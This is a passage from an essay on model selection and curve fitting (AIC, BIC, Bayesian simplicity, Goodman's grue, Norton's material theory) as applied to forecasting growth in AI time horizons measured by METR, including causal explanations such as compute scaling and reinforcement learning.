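The penalty needs no initial bias towards simple models, and MacKay gives all the candidates equal priors. Equal priors would not suit the physicist E. T. Jaynes's "Sure Thing" hypothesis, which is that the data would turn out exactly as they did. It has enormous evidence in its favour, but there is one such hypothesis for every possible data set, so each should get a very small prior. The exact polynomial through 15 points should also get a very small prior if someone proposes it only after seeing them.

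The range that remains after the data shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so each parameter costs a factor that grows like $\sqrt{n}$. If we keep that part of the penalty and drop everything that doesn't grow with the amount of data, we get the Bayesian information criterion,

$$\text{BIC} = -2\ln L + k\ln n.$$

BIC is thus a rough estimate of minus twice the logarithm of the evidence. *Comparing Dynamic Causal Models using AIC, BIC and Free Energy* points out that the approximation is exact only under conditions that analysts almost never meet, including unlimited data and flat priors. With 15 AIs, the terms that BIC drops, which include the forecaster's prior range for the bend, may matter as much as the ones that remain.

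With eight or more data points, BIC is the stricter of the two basic scores because $\ln n$ exceeds 2, and the difference matters most in long records. If the true trend is straight, a quadratic will still beat the line on AIC about 16% of the time, however much data there is, but on BIC that share falls towards zero as data is added. Statisticians therefore call BIC consistent, meaning that with enough data it identifies the true model, provided the true model is among the candidates. AIC is not consistent, but the unnecessary bends it allows in a long record are tiny and do little harm to predictions within the range of the data.

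### Forster and Sober against the Bayesians

Forster and Sober presented Akaike's theorem as a reason to do without Bayesian accounts of simplicity. Their best-known objection to those accounts is that a Bayesian who says simpler families are more probable seems to contradict the probability calculus. A straight line is a quadratic with zero curvature, so if the truth is in the straight-line family, it is also in the quadratic family. The straight-line family therefore cannot be more probable than the quadratic one, whatever the prior and the data.

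Bandyopadhyay, Boik and Basu avoid the contradiction by making the families mutually exclusive, so that a quadratic must have a nonzero bend. They then give the straight line a prior of 1/2, the quadratic 1/4 and the cubic 1/8, leaving 1/8 for everything else. They multiply each prior by the likelihood of the family's best-fitting curve and choose the family with the highest product.

In their example, a householder called Sue records her gas consumption and the outside temperature for nine months. The sum of squared errors is 1.300 for the straight line, 1.259 for the quadratic and 1.140 for the cubic. The products are 0.0087, 0.0050 and 0.0039, so the line ranks first although it fits worst. It also ranks first by AIC.

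Forster and Sober objected that this procedure seems to put all of a family's prior probability on one curve, which nobody could have named before seeing the data. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues replied that they spread the prior over all the parameter values and that their simple rule is the limit as the spread becomes infinitely wide. The algebra supports them, but they widen the priors in a way that penalizes every family equally, so MacKay's Occam factor cancels out and the preference for simplicity comes entirely from the sequence 1/2, 1/4, 1/8.

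They justify that sequence by saying that models with fewer parameters are easier to work with, and that a practical reason of this kind can also be a reason for belief. This seems the weakest part of their case, because the convenience of straight lines doesn't make AI progress any more likely to follow one. Forster and Sober's penalty at least has a derivation.

In practice the two penalties are close. With priors of 1/2 and 1/4, an extra parameter has to double the likelihood to be worth including. Under AIC it has to multiply the likelihood by $e$, about 2.7, so these priors penalize complicated models slightly less than AIC does. If the priors fell by a factor of $e$ with each parameter, the two methods would always agree.

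Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also argued that Forster and Sober overlook how much depends on the future data. In the following February, Sue uses 870 cubic feet of gas a day. At that month's temperature, the straight line predicts 934 and the quadratic 924, so the more complicated curve does better. But one month is weak evidence against a theorem about averages, and Sue had insulated her attic in the meantime, which Bandyopadhyay and colleagues concede no curve could have predicted. The example works better as an illustration of the theorem's main condition, that the new data come from the same source as the old. This condition matters for AI forecasting because a new training method could change the trend, as the insulation changed Sue's gas use.

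Other Bayesians define simplicity differently. Dowe, Gardner and Oppy, in *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians*, measure it by the length of a message that states a theory and then uses the theory to encode the data. A complicated theory takes longer to state, so it is preferred only if it shortens the encoded data by more than the extra length. One attraction of this measure is that the result doesn't depend on how the parameters are written. With flat priors it does, because a prior that is flat over doubling times is not flat over doublings per year, so two forecasters who both claim to know nothing can get different answers. But Belot (2015), in *Curve-Fitting for Bayesians?*, proves that some ways of preferring simple curves do not correspond to any prior that an orthodox Bayesian could adopt.

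Prasanta Bandyopadhyay has since moved towards choosing the criterion to suit the goal. In *Comparative Evidence-Based Model Choice*, Bandyopadhyay, Shetty and Brittan (2025) recommend AIC for prediction and BIC for explanation. That is a reason to start with AIC when forecasting the date an AI capability will arrive, using its corrected form if there are few data points. The recommendation helps less in working out whether AI is speeding up its own development, because BIC might show that the trend bends but can't distinguish between two causes that would produce the same bend.

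### Fifteen AIs and a bend

Take 15 frontier AIs and compare a straight line with a quadratic, both fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon. The line has three parameters (two coefficients and the variance of the errors) and the quadratic has four. With independent, normally distributed errors,

$$-2\ln L = n\ln\frac{\text{RSS}}{n} + \text{constant},$$

where RSS is the sum of squared errors. If the quadratic's penalty is larger by $\Delta$, it wins when

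$$\frac{\text{RSS}_{\text{quadratic}}}{\text{RSS}_{\text{line}}} < e^{-\Delta/n}.$$

For AIC, $\Delta$ is 2 and the ratio has to be below $e^{-2/15}$, or 0.875, so the quadratic must cut the squared error by about 12%. The last column below gives the chance that it would achieve the required cut if the true trend were straight.

| Score | Penalty, line | Penalty, quadratic | Cut needed | Chance of a false win |
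|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 6.0 | 8.0 | 12% | 22% |
| BIC | 8.1 | 10.8 | 17% | 15% |
| Corrected AIC | 8.2 | 12.0 | 22% | 9% |

A quadratic that cuts the error by 15% would score better on AIC and worse on the other two, so a claim of acceleration could depend on which score the analyst reports. A conventional significance test at the 5% level is stricter than all three and requires a cut of 28%. In the full Bayesian calculation, the required cut varies with the Occam factor. It would be about 19% for the forecaster with a factor of 1/5 and about 41% for the one with 1/50.

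Half of the wrongly chosen quadratics bend upwards and half bend downwards, so on AIC a steady exponential trend would look like acceleration in about one record in nine. A quadratic has to cut the error by more when the record is shorter. For the 11 points that titotal fitted, it would need to cut the error by 17% on AIC, 20% on BIC and 38% on corrected AIC.

These chances are probably too low for real AI data. All the AIs attempt the same tasks, and successive AIs from one developer have a lot in common, so their errors tend to come in runs. A run of high horizons at the end of a record looks just like an upward bend. Analysts also try several shapes. If they fit a quadratic, a power law and a broken line and report the best one, they have used more freedom than its parameter count indicates. Choosing the date of a break from the data makes the fit look especially good, because the analyst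 has in effect tested every possible date, so such a break deserves a heavier penalty than one ordinary parameter.

However, a better score for the straight line is only weak evidence of steady progress. Suppose the 15 AIs came out at even intervals over three years, and their horizons have errors with a standard deviation of half a doubling, which matches METR's typical error bars of a factor of two each way. The quadratic then breaks even, with $B$ equal to 1, when the doubling time falls from 4.8 months at the start of the record to 3.4 months at the end. With real acceleration of that size, the straight line would still have the better corrected AIC nearly four times in five. Yet three years after the last AI, the quadratic's horizon would be about ten times the line's.

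With a dozen or so points, the scores can confirm or rule out a dramatic bend, but they usually miss a moderate one. A quadratic can always fit the data at least as closely as a straight line, so reporting that it "fits better" is uninformative. Readers would learn much more from the size of the cut in squared error, the number of points, and the other shapes the analysts tried. When the scores are close, a forecaster can keep both curves and use the scores to weight them.

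### One slope or many?

The same principle explains why METR predicted results on held-out tasks better using success curves with one common slope than using curves with a separate slope for each AI. Data were less scarce in that case, and with results on about 230 tasks, a second parameter for each AI does not seem excessive.

The test grew out of a mistake in METR's fitting procedure, which until March 2026 included a term that pulled every slope towards zero. The term flattened the success curves and raised the 50% horizons of recent AIs, and removing it lowered some of those horizons by up to 20%. A slope of zero would mean that task length makes no difference to success, so zero was an odd target. It made more sense to pull each slope towards the average for all the AIs, and METR tried this with an increasingly strong pull.

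Predictions of the held-out tasks kept improving as the model pulled each AI's slope more strongly toward a shared value. The limiting case, in which all AIs have the same slope, predicted best on both squared error and likelihood. METR concluded that the noise from estimating a separate slope for each AI was "not worth it".

A stronger pull makes the model simpler. A slope that is free to take any value counts as one parameter, a slope fixed at the common value counts as none, and a slope under moderate pull counts as a fraction of one. Statisticians call this count the effective number of parameters. *Bayes is guaranteed to overfit* links it to the gap between accuracy on old data and accuracy on new data, the same gap that Akaike's theorem estimates.

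The test shows that the differences between AIs' slopes are too small, or too hard to measure, for separate estimates to help. It doesn't show that all AIs have the same slope, which would be surprising. One flexible method, a local regression that fits a separate line around each task length, predicted about as well as METR's standard formula.

The common slope lowers the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the leading AIs, from 12 hours to roughly 8 hours 20 minutes. It also makes the estimate much less sensitive to errors in the human times. METR's correction for those errors cut the original estimate by more than a third but lowers the common-slope estimate by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes.

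## Does the case for simplicity hold outside the range of the data?

Akaike's theorem gives a reason to prefer trend models with few parameters, and it applies to new AIs with the same spread of release dates as the old ones. Some philosophers object that the number of parameters depends on how one describes the data. Others accept the parameter count but point out that a forecast for 2030 concerns conditions nobody has observed.

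### Grue and slow time

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", whose definition depends on a chosen date, here the start of 2030. An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before that date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence thus seems to support "all emeralds are grue" as well as it supports "all emeralds are green", though they imply different colors for emeralds that miners first dig up in 2030.

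Goodman argued that how simple a property seems depends on the vocabulary one starts with. To us, "grue" (green if examined before 2030, otherwise blue) looks more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a date. But people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before 2030, otherwise green) would have to define green as "grue if examined before 2030, otherwise bleen", so for them the definition of green would mention a date.

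The same puzzle arises with AI trends. Suppose a "slow time" calendar matches the ordinary one until the end of 2026 and then runs at half speed. A straight line in slow time fits every AI released so far exactly as well as a straight line in ordinary time, and it has the same two coefficients, so both lines get the same AIC score. But the slow-time line implies that the doubling time will double in January 2027.

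In 1997 the philosopher Scott DeVito used Goodman's puzzle against Forster and Sober. He argued that redescribing a hypothesis can change its number of adjustable parameters, so their method for choosing between hypotheses requires first choosing how to describe the world. Forster replied in 1999 that Akaike's theorem uses the dimension of a family of curves, not the number of symbols in a formula. The dimension is the number of independent ways in which the curves can differ, and it stays the same when the family is redescribed, so straight lines in slow time are a two-dimensional family however one describes them.

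Forster seems right about the count, but it doesn't favor either family, because both have two dimensions. Someone also has to decide which families to compare before any score applies. Forecasters have a good reason to ignore slow time, because nothing about AI development suggests that its pace will suddenly halve at New Year. That reason comes from knowledge of AI, not from the number of parameters.

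Fixing a parameter can also make the count misleading. *Simplicity in Model Selection*, a 2021 chapter by the philosopher of science John Norton, takes a two-parameter model, fixes one parameter at its best-fitting value and presents the result as a one-parameter model. The fit is identical and the penalty is smaller, so the second version always scores better on AIC. This is plainly cheating if the fixed value came from the same data, but sometimes it is hard to tell where a value came from. If the shrinkage is fixed at *AI 2027*'s central value of 10% per doubling, the superexponential curve has two coefficients left, the same number as the straight line. Counting parameters then gives no reason to choose between steady doubling and a horizon that becomes infinite within four years.

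### Straight on which scale?

Slow time is an artificial example, but forecasters routinely choose between reasonable scales. In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), Norton simulates points that lie almost exactly on the line $y = x$ and then replaces each $x$ with the angle whose sine is $x$. Plotted against the angle, the true curve is part of a sine wave. Polynomials up to the fourth degree fit it closely within the range of the data but go wrong immediately outside it. The underlying relationship is the same, but a method that tries a straight line, then a quadratic, then a cubic, and so on will now never find the true curve.

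The same thing happens with time horizons. The table below describes an imaginary series of AIs whose horizon doubles at a steady rate and whose success curves have a slope of 1.

| Doublings | 50% horizon | Score on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 minutes | 11% |
| 1 | 15 minutes | 20% |
| 2 | 30 minutes | 33% |
| 3 | 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 | 2 hours | 67% |
| 5 | 4 hours | 80% |
| 6 | 8 hours | 89% |

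On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line. In raw minutes it curves steeply upwards, since the first doubling adds 7.5 minutes and the last adds four hours. As a test score it follows a sigmoid that is already levelling off. A forecaster who started with the scores and looked for the simplest curve would probably try a straight line through the middle of them. That line gains 17 points per doubling and passes 100% after three more doublings.

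The scale also determines how much each error counts in the fit. If METR's estimates were double the true horizons of two AIs, one with a true horizon of 4 minutes and the other 12 hours, the errors in raw time would be 4 minutes and 12 hours. A least-squares fit squares the errors, so the second would count more than 32,000 times as much as the first. On a logarithmic scale the two would count equally. METR's error bars are roughly a factor of two in each direction, so the logarithmic scale is the sensible one for fitting. But that reason comes from how METR measures horizons, and it doesn't show that AI progress is steady on that scale.

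The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks means that equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty. They found it in October 2026 by replacing the usual success curve, for METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs, with

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta - \beta f(\log_2 t),$$

where $\theta$ is an AI's ability, $t$ is the human time and $f$ converts human time into difficulty. METR's common-slope formula is the special case in which $f$ is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let $f$ be any smooth curve that never falls, and made all the AIs share it. In a fuller version, each task also has its own difficulty, scattered around the value that $f$ gives for its length.

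Both versions beat the common-slope formula on all 12 prediction measures tested, and the fitted $f$ is close to straight outside the flat stretch. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For most individual AIs, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence for the flat stretch comes mainly from pooling them.

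If $f$ has a flat stretch, the horizon and the ability cannot both grow steadily. If AI systems gained ability at a constant rate, their horizon would jump from 2 minutes to 30 and then grow more slowly again. If the horizon instead kept doubling at a constant rate, ability must have almost stopped growing while the horizon crossed that stretch. "Steady progress" can therefore refer to two different hypotheses, each of which is a straight line on its own scale.

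A further result gives the exponential some support. Nguyen and Fithian plotted the abilities $\theta$ directly, after choosing a suitable unit and starting point, and these matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$), more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's formula assumes a straight-line conversion and estimates each AI's horizon from its results on all the tasks, so a local flat stretch hardly affects the estimate. METR's plot is therefore close to a measure of general ability on these tasks, labelled in minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the roughly straight trend, which does not depend on the flat stretch. But the ability scale isn't neutral either, because its spacing depends on the assumed S-shape of the success curve.

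The distinction matters most for forecasts, because steady growth in ability gives a date for month-long tasks only if we know how difficult those tasks are for AIs. METR's longest task took about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why $f$ should stay straight for longer tasks. Suppose ability keeps rising at the pace that has doubled the horizon every 4 months. If $f$ stays straight, going from 30 hours to a month of work (167 hours) takes about two and a half doublings, or 10 months. It takes 5 months if each doubling of human time beyond 30 hours adds half as much difficulty as before, and 20 months if each adds twice as much. The claim that longer tasks become relatively easier is in effect a claim that $f$ flattens out, which data on shorter tasks cannot confirm.

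### Predicting under new conditions

In 2000 Forster pointed out the other limit of Akaike's theorem. The standard criteria, including AIC, mainly deal with errors in estimating parameters from noisy data. But an extrapolation can also fail because a family of curves that is accurate within the range of the data is wrong outside it. Forster suggested that simplicity might help to control these errors too. If so, the standard criteria penalise complexity for only some of the harm it does. Akaike's theorem, however, does not support his suggestion.

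In *Model Selection, Simplicity, and Scientific Inference*, Myrvold and Harper (2002) give an example in which the standard method works as intended but the extrapolation is useless. They draw 100 points between $x = -1$ and $x = 1$ from the bell curve $10e^{-x^2}$, add noise, and fit sums of sines and cosines. Five terms tend to do well, and more terms overfit. But the sines and cosines all repeat every two units, so the fitted curve has to return to about 10 at $x = 2$, where the true value is 0.18.

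Their other example uses the six planets known to Kepler. Kepler's law says that a planet's year is proportional to its distance from the sun raised to the power 3/2. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the measured values more closely. If all future data were further measurements of the same six planets, the polynomial would predict them better. But Uranus, discovered later, is twice as far from the sun as Saturn and has a year of 84 Earth years. Kepler's law predicts this correctly, whereas a least-squares polynomial fitted to Myrvold and Harper's figures gives about 170.

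Forecasting almost always means predicting under conditions that differ from those in which the data were collected. Moll, Steel and Montgomery argue in *AIC and the challenge of complexity* that Akaike's requirement that old and new data come from the same source is unlikely to hold for future observations, and that scientists who use AIC often overlook this.

One way to test whether a model holds outside the range of the data is to split the data by condition instead of at random, as Busemeyer and Wang (2000) propose in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*. The analyst fits each model under one set of conditions, checks that the parameter estimates are precise, and then holds them fixed. Each model then predicts the results under quite different conditions, and the analyst chooses the one with the smallest error. The method has no penalty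 for extra parameters, because an overfitted model should predict poorly under the new conditions. Ordinary cross-validation, which holds out a random part of the data, cannot test extrapolation in this way, however large the sample. With enough data the two parts become nearly identical, so a complex model that fits one also fits the other.

In their first demonstration, Busemeyer and Wang simulated how often consumers buy a product as its usefulness rises from 0 to 5. The true curve was S-shaped. They fitted three models to values up to 3.5 and tested them on the rest. A cubic fitted best but turned downwards beyond that range, implying that consumers would avoid the most useful products. A straight line predicted that more than 100% of consumers would buy. A logistic curve predicted best. It didn't match the true curve exactly, but it had to rise and stay between 0 and 1.

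Their second demonstration concerned choices between gambles. People find it harder to tell which of two gambles is better when the payoffs vary widely, and only one of the three models included this effect. Busemeyer and Wang simulated choices from a process fitted to real students' decisions, estimated the models on small and medium payoffs, and tested them on large ones. Lower numbers are better:

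| Model | Parameters | AIC, small and medium payoffs | Error, large payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, without the effect | 1 | 841 | 6,420 |
| Complex, without the effect | 6 | 45 | 74,216 |
| With the effect | 2 | 177 | 272 |

AIC chose the six-parameter model, which then did more than ten times worse than the one-parameter model. But in the consumer example, the cubic had at least given usable predictions where the straight line gave impossible ones. Neither simplicity nor flexibility was a reliable guide outside the original range. In both cases, the winning model had the right constraint built in. However, Busemeyer and Wang knew which constraint was right because they wrote the true processes themselves, and someone forecasting AI capabilities lacks that knowledge.

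The criterion is even harder to apply to AI trends. It assumes that the parameters stay the same under the new conditions, but a new training method could easily change them. The models' predictions must also differ enough for a test to separate them, which could take about two years for models with constant and shrinking doubling times. A more promising test would check directly whether $f$ stays straight, by fitting success curves to tasks of under an hour and predicting results on tasks of more than eight hours. But METR estimated, rather than measured, how long most of its longest tasks take humans, so errors in those estimates could look like a bend in $f$.

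### Facts instead of simplicity

Norton concludes from cases like these that no general rule of simplicity exists. According to his "material theory" of induction, facts about a particular domain justify each inference from the known to the unknown, and scientists who appeal to simplicity are using shorthand for such facts.

Norton illustrates this with bird tracks on a beach, which we interpret using what we know about birds. We infer one bird from a single line of left and right footprints, without considering two one-legged birds hopping in step, because one-legged birds are rare. One bird is also the simpler hypothesis. But when tracks criss-cross the whole beach, we infer a flock because flocks are common, although one very busy bird would be simpler.

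Curve fitting works the same way in Norton's account. Nineteenth-century astronomers who sighted a new comet tried a parabola first, then an ellipse, then a hyperbola, rather than starting with a straight line. They knew that comets have very elongated orbits, which are hard to tell from a parabola near the sun. Physics can also determine the scale on which to fit a line. A signal that passes through an absorbing material loses the same percentage of its strength with every metre, so the logarithm of its strength plotted against distance is a straight line. If the signal instead spreads out through empty space, it weakens with the square of the distance, and the plot is straight only if distance is on a logarithmic scale too.

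Kepler's law supports Norton's view. Myrvold and Harper trust it beyond the known planets because Newton connected it to a cause. Each planet's orbit gives a separate estimate of the acceleration the sun would produce at any given distance. At seven times the Earth's distance, the six estimates all lie between 0.8055 and 0.8120, in units of the Earth's distance per year squared. The coefficients of the fourth-degree polynomial have no such connection to a cause, so nothing suggests that they will hold elsewhere. Forster (2006), in *A Philosopher's Guide to Empirical Success*, likewise came to regard agreement between independent measurements as a kind of success that AIC misses. A doubling time estimated from a single chart has not been tested for this kind of agreement.

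Applied to AI, the theory implies that a straight line on METR's chart justifies a forecast only if whatever has kept it straight will continue. That seems correct, but the theory is little help when the relevant facts are in dispute, as they are for AI. Two forecasters who disagree about whether AIs already speed up AI research will consider different extrapolations justified, and the theory gives a third person no way to weigh them.

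The material theory also faces a threat of regress. Astronomers knew about the orbits of comets only by generalising from earlier comets, and that inference needed its own supporting facts. If the chain has to end somewhere, it might end in a general preference for simple hypotheses. In an earlier paper, Norton argued that the material theory escapes the traditional problem of induction, because the simple reasoning that defeats universal rules does not cause comparable trouble for local facts. Even if that is right, a forecaster with few well-established facts still has to choose a curve.

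A third difficulty is that part of the argument for parsimony still holds outside the range of the data. In the earlier case of 15 AIs released over three years, with errors of half a doubling, noise moves a fitted quadratic about 1.4 times as much as a fitted line at the end of the record. Three years after the record ends, it moves the quadratic five times as much. By then, noise alone typically makes the line wrong by a factor of 1.6 and the quadratic wrong by a factor of 10.

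Leaving out a real bend also does more damage as the forecast gets longer. Suppose the true trend is a quadratic, and write $c\,q(t)$ for the part of it that no straight line can imitate. At date $t$, the extra expected squared errors are

$$\text{line: } c^2 q(t)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{quadratic: } \frac{\sigma^2 q(t)^2}{\sum_i q(t_i)^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single measurement and the sum runs over the AIs in the record. The factor $q(t)^2$ appears in both, so it cancels when we compare them. The line predicts better on average if $c^2\sum_i q(t_i)^2$ is less than $\sigma^2$, whether the forecast is for next month or for 2030. This is the same condition as before, that $B$ is below 1.

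The result depends on one fact about the domain, namely that the trend keeps following the same quadratic. With a ceiling or a new training method, it would no longer do so. Norton makes a similar point about AIC in general, that we can expect its choices to extrapolate well only if the truth is among the models considered. Even that isn't enough with 15 AIs, because the scores usually fail to detect a moderate bend.

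Parsimony is therefore still useful for deciding how many parameters the data can support, once a forecaster has other reasons to take a family of curves seriously. But it gives no reason to think that the horizon will keep doubling at a constant rate, or that the logarithm of human time is the right scale for month-long tasks. Norton accepts that parsimony is also a sensible way to organise a search. Edwin Hubble proposed in 1929 that galaxies recede at speeds proportional to their distance. If he had fitted a tenth-degree polynomial instead, new data would have taken much longer to expose a mistake. A constant doubling time has the same advantage, because a run of AIs well above or below the line is easy to notice, while a more flexible curve could fit them.

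## What does a causal mechanism add to a fitted curve?

A forecaster who knows why the time horizon has been doubling might be able to tell whether it will keep doubling at a constant rate, which can't be determined from parsimony. If growth depends on how many chips developers buy, for example, their orders for next year are evidence about next year's horizon, and a curve fitted to release dates doesn't include that evidence. But people can think of a cause for almost any curve. For instance, titotal attached a story to each of six curves whose forecasts differed by years, and endorsed none of them. A causal story adds something to a fitted curve only if it implies something else that forecasters can check.

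### Growing inputs

The most common explanation of the trend starts with money. Developers spend more on chips every year, so they can train AIs with more computing power, or compute. Their researchers also find better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same compute. Forecasters multiply the two, training compute $C$ and the efficiency of algorithms $A$, and call the product effective compute. If the horizon $H$ grows as some power $k$ of effective compute, then

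$$\ln H = \text{constant} + k(\ln C + \ln A).$$

Exponential growth in $C$ and $A$ gives a straight line on the logarithmic chart, and the line bends down when either of them slows.

An advantage of this explanation is that people can measure compute without looking at time horizons. *METR Time Horizons* cites a finding by Whitfill and colleagues that compute historically grew three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as the horizon, and gives a figure of roughly tenfold a year for effective compute. The essay also predicts that cost will limit the scale-up, since continuing it after 2030 would take trillions of dollars.

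These figures allow a rough estimate of the bend. Suppose compute has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, algorithmic progress has contributed another factor of 2.9, and the horizon has doubled every 7 months, as in METR's original trend. If compute growth fell to a factor of 1.5 a year and algorithms kept improving at the old rate, the doubling time would lengthen to about 11 months. But researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so algorithmic progress would probably slow too. If it slowed in the same proportion, the doubling time would be about 22 months. The causal mechanism therefore lets us predict the direction of the bend with some confidence, but its size only to within a factor of two.

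The record so far is a poor test of whether a causal mechanism forecasts better than a fitted curve. Compute has grown and algorithms have improved together over time, so a regression on compute and a regression on release dates fit about equally well. Comparing AIs that came out at the same time but used very different amounts of compute would provide a better test.

The story also does not explain why progress sped up. From 2024 the horizon grew about tenfold a year without a matching jump in compute, and *METR Time Horizons* concludes that capability depends less on compute than people had believed. Faster algorithmic progress may account for the speedup, but analysts usually estimate the algorithmic term $A$ as whatever part of the gain compute does not explain, so some value of $A$ will fit any result.

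### A constant rate of failure

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple reason why AIs do worse on longer tasks. Suppose an AI has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t} = 2^{-t/T}, \qquad T = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the failure rate. Physicists describe radioactive decay with the same formula. The half-life $T$ is the AI's 50% horizon, and every further half-life of task length halves the chance of success.

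A more flexible alternative is the Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T)^\kappa}.$$

With $\kappa$ equal to 1 it is Ord's formula. With $\kappa$ below 1 the failure rate falls as tasks get longer, so an extra hour does less harm on a long task than on a short one. For an AI with a 50% horizon of one hour, the two curves and METR's own formula with a slope of 1 give these chances of success:

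| Task length | Constant failure rate | Weibull, $\kappa$ = 0.7 | METR's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 77% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 16% | 20% |
| 24 hours | 0.000006% | 0.2% | 4% |

A constant failure rate makes the 80% horizon 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter, which corresponds to a $\kappa$ between about 0.6 and 0.8. This is only a rough check, because their 80% horizons come from METR's formula, but it suggests that the failure rate falls with length.

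The likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Most successes on very long tasks come from the kinds of work that an AI rarely gets wrong, so an extra hour of such work barely lowers its chance of success. METR's results for GPT-5 support this. If GPT-5, with its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, failed at a constant rate, it would have a 63% chance of passing a 90-minute task and a less than 3% chance of passing all of eight independent attempts. Yet it passed about a third of the tasks of roughly that length on every attempt and failed another third on every attempt. Most of its failures therefore depended on whether the task required something GPT-5 couldn't do, rather than on random slips.

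Task length does not predict an AI's success on every set of tasks. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance software jobs, and the price of a job should be a decent proxy for how long it takes. METR reports that OpenAI found no correlation between price and an AI's success rate on this benchmark, and METR has no explanation for this.

Ord's model explains the pattern across tasks, but by itself it doesn't explain growth over time. The horizon doubles whenever the failure rate $\lambda$ halves, so "the horizon doubles every seven months" and "the failure rate halves every seven months" are the same claim. If we also assume that the failure rate falls as a power of the amount of training data, and that developers increase their data exponentially, then the horizon grows exponentially too. But the growth in data would then be the whole explanation, and the half-life would only convert its effect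 into hours.

### Base ability times reasoning ability

The idea that each method levels off while a new one takes over has a precise version. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, split an AI's horizon into a base ability, which comes from more data and larger AIs, and a reasoning ability, which comes from training the AI to work through a problem in steps. For an AI released on date $d$ and trained to reason, the horizon is

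$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\bigr),$$

where $b$ and $r$ are both sigmoids. For other AIs the bracket equals 1. Multiplying the two abilities is reasonable, since reasoning requires a strong base and makes a strong base much more useful.

They fitted this formula to METR's results for 15 leading AIs, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Base ability had its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning ability was due to reach its own on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. A single sigmoid, fitted directly to the 15 horizons, had its inflection point on 6 June 2025. They also tried exponentials and splines (flexible curves made of joined polynomials) in place of the two sigmoids, and compared all the fits by their mean squared error:

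| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 |
| Base × reasoning, sigmoids | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base × reasoning, splines | 512 |
| Base × reasoning, exponentials | 2,875 |

The single sigmoid seems to do much better when errors are measured in raw time, evidently in minutes, but the newest AIs dominate that measure. Overestimating GPT-5's horizon by 10% counts as nearly 12 times as bad as giving GPT-4 a horizon of zero.

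Errors of 40 minutes on three of the 15 AIs would account for nearly all of the exponential's total squared error. For an AI like GPT-5, 40 minutes is an error of about 30%, well within METR's usual error bars of a factor of two. The comparison also favours the single sigmoid, because it scores both curves by squared error in raw time, which is what Ge and colleagues minimised when they fitted the sigmoid. METR fitted its line by minimising squared error in the logarithm of time.

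The error in the last row of the table also needs careful interpretation. If $\gamma_2$ is close to zero, the product of exponentials approaches a plain exponential, so it should fit at least as well as METR's curve. Its error is eight times larger because Ge and colleagues fitted the product models to passes and failures on individual tasks, but scored them on horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that they scored every curve on the data used to fit it, and that their product models have more parameters than METR's line. They reasonably present the plateau as a plausible alternative.

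The two inflection dates deserve less trust than the idea behind them. Almost every AI in the sample after November 2024 could reason, so the data show only the product of the two abilities. The horizons would be the same whether reasoning improved quickly while base ability stayed flat or base ability improved while reasoning stayed flat, and the fit distinguishes these cases mainly by the curve shapes it assumes. Data from leading AIs without reasoning training would distinguish them directly, but developers have mostly stopped making such AIs.

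Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially until the first inflection, then more and more slowly, and levels off after the last one. With two sigmoids, the growth rate roughly halves at the first inflection. METR's trend became steeper around 2024, so a plain product of sigmoids does not match it. The fitted formula can match it only because it gives AIs with reasoning a bonus that earlier AIs lacked.

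Ge and colleagues say their model assumes that progress will level off and stop without another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. (The single sigmoid's ceiling, about twice the mid-2025 horizon, was soon exceeded.) Using the model to forecast a plateau therefore requires judging whether another breakthrough is coming, which they leave to experts in the field.

### A gain that can happen only once

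*METR Time Horizons* attributes the steeper trend since 2024 to a single input that briefly grew much faster than the rest. Developers used to devote very little of their compute to reinforcement learning. Once they saw how much it improved reasoning, they could increase it many times over without buying more chips, by giving it a larger share. This growth cannot last long. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of training compute and its share rises tenfold a year, it uses all of that compute after two years and can then grow only as fast as the total.

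The resulting curve is two parallel lines on the logarithmic chart, joined by a steeper stretch. In the essay's example, horizons double every 3.5 months instead of every 7 for two years, which makes them about ten times longer than they would have been. Progress is then two years ahead of the old trend and continues at the old pace. A forecaster in the middle of the steep stretch sees only that progress has accelerated, and a quadratic fitted then would project the acceleration far into the future.

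This explanation is more informative than most because it implies when the fast pace should end. The share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning is a definite number, though developers rarely publish it. The explanation also implies that AIs should have gained most where a computer can check the answers, as in coding and mathematics. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks than for software tasks, but it attributes the gap to things like poor perception. Shorter horizons also don't show that growth was slower.

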